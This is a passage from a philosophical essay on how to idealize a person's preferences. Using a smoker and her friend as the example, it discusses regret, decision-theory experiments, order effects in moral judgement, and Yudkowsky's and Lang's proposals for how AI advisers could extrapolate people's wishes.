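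One reply is that a parameter setting can be a way to measure what a person already wants. Sobel discusses Donald Hubin, who relies on people's actual intrinsic desires, the things they already want for their own sake. When someone is disappointed to get what she thought she wanted, Hubin takes this as a sign that she never intrinsically desired it. Bernard Williams's example of a man who drinks petrol, believing it is gin, fits this account well, because learning what is in the bottle would change only his view of how to get a drink. If Hubin is right, there is a hidden fact about what the disappointed woman wants, and some ways of informing her reveal it more reliably than others.

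However, Sobel reports that Enoch asks Hubin why intrinsic desires should count and other desires should not. The woman may really have the intrinsic desire, but we need a further premise to make it the standard for what the friend should do. Hubin's account also helps little with the cello, since the woman at forty may have had no intrinsic desire for it that any setting of the idealization parameters could reveal.

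Sobel's own defence, which uses the ice-cream test, also relies on a fact, but one about the options, such as how it feels to wake up on the sixtieth day without a cigarette. That fact does not specify which option she should prefer.

#### Why the regret bound does not carry over

The other large difference is in how bad the outcome can be. The bound of half the largest possible regret relied on the candidates including the negative of every reward function. No sensible setting would make the woman want the opposite of everything she now wants, so a friend who is unsure about the settings faces a milder problem.

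Present bias shows how much milder this ambiguity is. In the earlier example, hiding the cigarettes for the evening left the woman 1.4 better off if β was a mistake and 2.02 worse off if β was part of what she wanted. If these are the only two settings, the largest possible regret is 2.02, and half of that is 1.01. If the friend hides the cigarettes with probability q, his expected regret is 1.4(1 − q) if β was a mistake and 2.02q if it was part of what she wanted. Both are about 0.83 when q is about 0.41. That is below 1.01, so the lower bound of half the largest regret does not hold here.

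A compromise may do better still. Suppose that if β is a mistake, giving her a patch for the evening is worth 11 and going without is worth 11.4, while if β is not a mistake, the patch is worth 9.5 and smoking is worth 10. The patch's regret is then 0.4 under the first setting and 0.5 under the second. This advantage disappears if we add the exact negatives of both settings to the list, because an option that is nearly the best under one set of values is nearly the worst under its negative.

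This difference seems important for practice, but it comes from comparing all possible planners with only the sensible idealization settings, so it does not show that the two ambiguities are of different kinds. If we allow every procedure that someone might call an idealization, including hypnosis and the potted plant, the idealized values could be anything. And if we allow only planners that seem sensible in people, far fewer reward functions remain as candidates. In both cases, somebody has to decide what counts as sensible. Nearly everyone would agree that the potted plant should be excluded and that people's temperature λ is positive. Both are normative assumptions, and they are useful because so few people dispute them.

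### The choice as an unfinished definition

So far, we have treated the rival settings as competing answers to the question of what the woman values. On another view, they answer different questions, and nobody has yet said which one we mean to ask. On this view, "what she would want on reflection" is incomplete, like a town rule that shops must close at dusk. If the council later defines dusk as thirty minutes after sunset, it is completing the rule rather than discovering when dusk really was, so shopkeepers who closed forty minutes after sunset last winter were not mistaken about when dusk fell.

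One reason for this view is that people may not have precise values for an idealization to uncover. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, points out that economists model people's attitudes as precise when they are often fuzzy. A woman may prefer "on the whole" not to smoke tonight, without that preference having any exact strength. If so, the β of 0.7 describes the model that economists fitted to her, and asking whether the figure belongs to her values or to her planner assumes more structure than she has.

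Infante and colleagues give another argument against the idea of an undistorted chooser. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, the memory of IBM's Big Blue computer and Gandhi's self-control, and knows every published fact, but is otherwise just like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to choose whichever food the cafeteria displays prominently. They ask whether the position of the cream cake would affect SuperReasoner too, and it is hard to see why it wouldn't. If Joe has no settled view about cake, then intelligence, memory and self-control do not give him one, and something else has to determine his choice. Likewise, a perfectly informed and self-controlled version of the woman might still buy cigarettes when they are on open shelves and walk past when they are behind a shutter. Idealizing her would then not settle the question it was meant to settle.

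Even a demand for consistency can have this result. In a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 in the second.

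These choices violate expected utility theory. Suppose winning nothing has utility 0, winning $2,500,000 has utility 1 and winning $500,000 has utility u. The first choice requires u > 0.1 + 0.89u, or 0.11u > 0.1. The second requires 0.1 > 0.11u. Both cannot be true, so the person would have to change one of her choices to be consistent. Infante and colleagues note that the theory does not determine which one. The consistent version of her could therefore be either of two people, one more cautious than the other.

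Defenders of purification need not believe in a hidden chooser either. *The econ within or the econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality (roughly, reasoning well) from structural rationality (roughly, having attitudes that fit together). It argues that the structural notion makes sense of purification without placing a rational agent inside each person. On this account, consistency is a standard we apply to the woman's attitudes from outside. This answers the complaint that psychologists have never found the inner agent, but it also gives up the most obvious candidate for a hidden fact.

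On the unfinished-definition view, as on the planner-reward reading, observation cannot determine the setting, and the choice matters. The choice is also more than a convention on this view, because what happens to the woman depends on it. The two differ on the fourth test, and that difference affects how the friend should deal with his uncertainty.

If there is a hidden fact, he can treat the two settings as rival hypotheses. Suppose he assigns a probability of 0.6 to her present bias being a mistake. Hiding the cigarettes then has an expected benefit of 0.6 × 1.4 − 0.4 × 2.02 ≈ 0.03, so he should hide them, but at a probability of 0.59 he should leave them where they are. His decision can be wrong even if nobody ever finds out, and he has a reason to keep his options open in case he learns more.

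If the definition is unfinished, the 0.6 is not the probability of anything, just as there is no 60% chance that the median is the true typical income. He can still weight the two settings 0.6 and 0.4, and the arithmetic will be the same, but the weights then express how much he thinks each of her possible wishes ought to count. She can object to them without offering evidence about her psychology, and he cannot answer her by saying that he has studied her more closely than she has studied herself.

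The view is convincing for the order of arguments, where even a complete account of the woman's mind does not indicate a correct order. It is less convincing when she refuses patches because she wrongly believes that they cause cancer. When the friend says that she is making a mistake, he does not seem to be finishing a definition, and she would probably agree with him once she had read the leaflet.

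## Whether more data can settle the choice of idealization parameters

The leaflet is an easy case, because the woman would probably be grateful to whoever showed it to her. The friend might hope to settle the harder cases in the same way, by finding out more. He could look at what people want after hearing arguments and thinking about them. He could check whether the settings he is choosing between lead to different advice. Or he could ask the woman how she wants him to idealize her.

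### Choices before and after an argument

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied what people choose after hearing an argument against their initial answer. They used Allais's puzzle, in which many people take the safer option in the first of two choices and the riskier option in the second. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of choice rules out this combination, chose the same way when Allais gave him the puzzle in Paris in 1952. He later changed his second choice after picturing the prizes as a lottery with 100 tickets.

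| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First choice, riskier option | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Second choice, safer option | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Second choice, riskier option | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option he takes. Savage's sure-thing principle is that such tickets should not affect the decision. The two choices are identical on the other eleven tickets, so anyone who takes the safer option in one should take it in the other. Someone who agrees with Allais can reply that a guaranteed fortune is worth protecting, and that the second choice doesn't offer one.

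Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people both choices, and 59% of them violated the principle. Each person then read an argument against their own choices and chose again. Most people kept their original choices, whether or not they had violated the principle.

The prizes were imaginary and the sample was very small, but economists have since repeated the experiment with 147 people who could win real money. Of the 60 who violated the principle at first, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who obeyed it at first, 33 violated it after reading the opposing argument. The number of violators therefore barely changed, from 60 to 61. Their violations were at first split about equally between the two possible directions, but afterwards 50 of the 61 were in the direction Allais had defended.

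Data can answer whether people accept the principle once they understand the case for it, and in the experiment a large minority did not. This result shows what people want under one setting of the idealization parameters, in which they spent a few minutes with a single argument against their first choice.

Some decision theorists go further and propose that a principle is a requirement of rationality for a person only if she accepts it once someone has explained it to her. On this view, the people who heard Savage's argument and still disagreed were not making a mistake. The proposal is attractive because it uses each person's own standards. But adopting it already means choosing a setting for the idealization parameters, because it gives more weight to what she chooses just after an explanation than to what she chose before it or would choose after another week's thought.

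A deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, makes more of the setting explicit. A random sample of citizens answer a questionnaire, read briefing papers, spend a weekend or so in moderated small groups with a chance to question experts, and then answer the questionnaire again. The organisers have to decide who writes the papers, which experts to invite and how long everyone stays. If the woman's friend ran such a weekend for smokers, he could learn a good deal about what she would want at the end of one. To act on the result, he would still have to assume that he should go by those wants rather than the ones she would have after a month at home with her family.

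### Order effects that survive reflection

In the example with invented numbers, the side the woman ended up on depended on whether she heard the argument from craving or the argument from fear first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether order also affects real people who have good reason to resist it. They studied 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects.

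Each participant judged two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. One was Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating for diverting the boxcar was 3.2 when people judged it first and 4.2 when they judged it right after Push or Drop. Many people seem to have carried over some of their disapproval of the earlier case.

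The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. On the first case, these participants typically took 98 seconds, twice as long as the others. Reflection made a difference, because only 39% of this group gave both cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But it did not detectably reduce the effect of order. So a friend who has decided how long the woman should reflect still has to decide what she should hear first.

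The philosophers were about as sensitive to order as the other academics, including those who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. That shift is bigger than among the other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later work has confirmed that order affects moral philosophers as much as other people.

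Wording mattered even more. In another part of the experiment, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. Participants chose between a programme that would save 200 of them for certain and one with a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Among the philosophers, 32% chose the risky programme when the description gave the number who would be saved, and 79% chose it when the description gave the number who would die. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. A leaflet for the smoker can likewise give the number of people like her who will be alive at seventy or the number who will be dead, and a setting in which "she knows the exact risks" does not specify which number she is given.

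These results differ from the example of the two arguments in timescale (ninety-eight seconds rather than a year) and in subject, since participants judged a stranger's conduct rather than planning their own lives. Participants also did not hear the same arguments repeatedly, so the experiment does not show whether people would settle more and more firmly into the view they met first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also leave open whether some of the effects are rational. Someone who has just condemned a man for pushing a hiker may have good reason to scrutinize the man who diverts the boxcar more closely. The data show that order affects judgements, but not which order leads to better ones.

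### How much the experiment reveals about one person

Among participants who judged Push and Switch, 24% gave both cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 45% did so when it came second. Each participant saw the cases in only one order, and nobody knows how they would have answered in the other. The data therefore do not quite show that order made the difference for 21% of participants.

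If everyone who would give equal ratings with Switch first would also give them with Switch second, order matters only to the remaining 45 − 24 = 21%. If nobody would give equal ratings in both orders, order matters to 24 + 45 = 69%. The results are fully consistent with any share from 21% to 69%, and more participants would hardly change that range.

Economists call this partial identification, because the data narrow the answer without determining it. If we assume that judging Push first never makes anyone less inclined to rate the two cases the same, the answer is exactly 21%. That assumption may be right, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because the assumption concerns answers that people didn't give.

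The friend has the same problem. Even after a perfect trial of the two arguments on thousands of smokers, he might not know whether their order matters for this woman, and he can't try both orders on her.

### When several settings give the same advice

Data can also help by showing that the choice of setting matters less than it seemed to. Suppose the friend can afford one birthday present for the woman. He is considering a place on a stop-smoking course, a carton of her usual cigarettes, and a lung scan. He has studied people like her and estimated how much each present would be worth to her by the standards she would have under each of three settings.

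| | She knows the exact risks | Six months without nicotine | A year of reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting course | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Carton of cigarettes | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Lung scan | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The scan beats the carton by 2, 2 and 1 under the three settings, so the friend can rule out the carton without deciding which setting is right. But the scan's advantage over the course is 4, −4 and 5. Which of those two is better depends on the setting, so he can't yet choose between them.

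Comparing the presents within each setting is important because their separate ranges overlap. The carton is worth between 2 and 6 and the scan between 4 and 7, so an adviser who looked only at these ranges would wrongly conclude that the carton might be the better present.

Comparisons within a setting also don't require a common scale. If we double every number in the middle column, the scan still beats the carton there. But rules that trade one setting off against another do require a common scale. One such rule is to pick the present whose largest regret under any of the settings is smallest. In the table, the largest regret is 4 for the scan, 5 for the course and 6 for the carton, so the rule picks the scan. Doubling the middle column raises the scan's largest regret to 8 and leaves the course's at 5, so the rule picks the course. A change of units, which was harmless when the woman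 had a single reward function, now changes which present she gets. To fix the units, the friend would have to decide how much weight to give the wishes of a woman free of nicotine relative to those of a woman who has thought for a year.

Better estimates could make the disagreement disappear. If the course were worth 8 under all three settings, say because the people who run it are good company whether or not anyone quits, it would be the best present under each of them. The friend could then buy it without choosing a setting, though he still would not know which one was right. Similarly, the observer could predict an agent's behaviour in new winds without identifying its reward. This kind of partial knowledge is good enough for many purposes.

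#### Who decides which settings are on the list?

The agreement holds only among the settings on the friend's list. Adding a setting can remove a shared verdict but never create one. Suppose he adds a fourth, in which the woman vividly imagines sitting in a hospital corridor waiting for her results. By the standards she would have then, the scan is worth 1 and the carton 3, so the scan no longer wins in every setting. He will leave this setting out if he thinks her dread of hospitals distorts her judgement, and keep it if he thinks the dread reflects what she cares about. Which settings are admissible is still a normative question, and data about what she would want under each of them cannot settle it.

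He also has to assume that agreement among the admissible settings is a good enough reason to act. But the woman may not want a scan. If her present wishes are one of the admissible settings, her refusal breaks the agreement. If they are not, he would be overruling her because three hypothetical versions of her would want the scan.

#### What to do about the remaining disagreements

Yudkowsky's machine would likewise act only where extrapolated wishes agree. Where a person's wishes could settle in several different places, Yudkowsky says the machine should "hold satisficing avenues open", which means preserving a good enough route to each instead of choosing between them. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, a young system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

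Yudkowsky does not require unanimity when he combines the wishes of many people, because that would give every person a veto. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a slight and muddled one held by 60%. But if the friend treated his settings in the same way, he would have to compare the strength of wishes across settings, which again requires the common scale he lacks.

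Keeping options open is often sensible. The friend could give the woman the money and let her choose between the course and the scan in a few months. When the choice is about smoking, though, waiting is not neutral. Each year she smokes makes some futures less likely, including the one in which she wants to quit and is still well enough to enjoy it, but hiding her cigarettes for an evening is easy to undo. So a friend who tries only to preserve her options may favour her quitting without having judged that she wants to quit.

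### Letting the woman choose the setting

The friend could ask the woman how she wants to be idealized instead of drawing up the list himself. Yudkowsky includes this step in his proposal, under which a volition is to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Before determining what Fred wants, the machine would determine which of his desires he wants it to take into account. If Fred would rather it ignored his hatred of Steve, it would do so.

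What people want in this respect is an empirical question, and the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck have studied a version of it. Before participants made any choices, they asked them which rules they wanted their choices to follow. When they presented the sure-thing principle in general terms, 83% of participants wanted to follow it, but 75% of those then violated it. When they pointed out the conflict, 34% of the violators changed their choices to fit the rule and 16% gave up the rule.

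This result seems to support correcting people's choices by their own standards. But in the experiment with 147 people, who saw the principle applied to two gambles they had just chosen between, as many people violated it after the arguments as before. The experiments differ in several ways, so the way the researchers presented the principle may not explain the different results. If it does, then how people wish to be idealized depends on whether we ask them in general or about a particular case, and someone has to decide which answer to use.

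Schwitzgebel and Cushman's earlier *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) found that the order in which philosophers judged particular cases also affected which general moral principles they then endorsed. Depending on the order, 62% or 46% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, roughly that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The effect did not appear in the 2015 experiment, where the figures were 59% and 62%, so we should not put much weight on it. Still, the rules by which people want to be judged may be no more stable than the judgements those rules are supposed to correct.

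#### Settings that endorse themselves

Suppose the answers are stable and the friend knows all of them. For each setting θ, let F(θ) be the setting the woman would choose for her own idealization if she were idealized under θ. Consider three settings.

- Under A, she hears the argument from craving before the argument from fear.
- Under B, she hears the argument from fear before the argument from craving.
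- Under C, she is as she is this morning, with a cough and no settled view about smoking.

After A, she is wary of arguments for smoking and thinks anyone in her position should hear about craving before hearing those arguments, so F(A) = A. After B, she is wary of arguments for quitting, and F(B) = B for a similar reason. This morning, her cough makes her prefer to hear about craving first, so F(C) = A.

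| Starting point | Setting she would choose | Setting she would choose after that |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A |
| B | B | B |
| C | A | A |

Yudkowsky asks that a procedure for extrapolating someone's wishes be consistent under reflection. A and B both meet this requirement, yet they give opposite advice about smoking. If the friend starts from A or C, he ends at A, and if he starts from B, he stays at B. Since he already knows F completely, more data cannot help him choose between A and B.

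If F(B) had been A, every starting point would have led to A, and the friend would not have needed to choose one. If F(A) had been B and F(B) had been A, the answer would have alternated between A and B forever, because each version of the woman would have preferred to be judged by the other. With a finite number of settings, applying F repeatedly must lead either to a setting that F maps to itself or to a cycle like this one. Evidence could in principle settle how many such endpoints there are and which starting points lead to each.

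Even if every path led to a single setting, that would not show that the setting was good. Suppose a setting includes ten years in a sect whose members trust nobody outside it. A woman who had spent those years in the sect would want it to decide how to idealize her, so she would choose the same setting again. If the sect was also good at recruiting, every other setting might lead to this one. To rule this setting out, the friend would have to say what is wrong with the way the sect wins people over, and he would not learn that from F.

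#### Starting from the actual person

The natural response is that the friend should start from C. Yudkowsky points out that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", because asking people how they want to be extrapolated already requires some procedure for working out the answer. The actual woman does not seem an arbitrary place to begin, since it is her life and her lungs. The women under A and B are imaginary, and any authority their opinions have over her presumably comes from the fact that she would accept them as advisers. Starting anywhere else would let whoever chose the starting point steer the result.

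The woman can be competent to choose the setting without being competent to decide whether to smoke, because people often judge advisers better than they judge the question itself. A patient who knows no medicine can still choose a sensible doctor, and she may know that she thinks more clearly about cigarettes after breakfast than after dinner.

"Start from her as she is" doesn't specify which actual version of the woman the friend should start from, because she changes during the day. C was the woman this morning. By evening her cough has gone, she has had a good dinner with friends, and she suspects that her worries about illness have been controlling her life. If asked now, she would rather hear the argument from fear first, so she would choose B.

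An AI adviser would face Lang's Anchoring Problem here. If it kept to the values the woman had on the morning she signed up, it would hold her to A even if she came to regard A as a mistake, but if it followed whatever she now wanted, its advice might change twice a day. Lang recommends that the adviser instead reason with its user. It should point out when her aims, past commitments and behaviour conflict, and ask whether she is giving way or really changing her mind. It should accept a radical change of course only for an equally radical reason, such as a transformative experience.

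This is good advice for the friend too. He could tell the woman in the evening what she said that morning, and the next morning what she said the evening before. She might then notice the pattern and form a view about it, which would be better evidence of how she wants to be treated than either answer alone. But she would form that view at a particular time, after hearing the two reports in a particular order. And if the friend has to judge whether she is lapsing or changing her mind, he needs an account of the difference. Lang says a workable adviser would need one too.

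Yudkowsky accepts that the starting point has a large effect in practice, and that the programmers would choose it. He tries to limit the damage by asking for a first procedure that can replace itself entirely and has not already taken steps that are hard to reverse. In the example, this favours starting from C, because it is the only one of the three that the woman would leave. But it doesn't settle whether to ask her in the morning or the evening, and once she has reached A or B she has no wish to leave it.

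The friend therefore still needs the premise that he should be guided by the woman's own view, at a particular time, of how she should be idealized. Many people would accept that premise, and they could defend it by appealing to respect for her as the person who has to live with the result. They could not defend it by asking her, because her answer would support the premise only if her view already had the authority to guide him.
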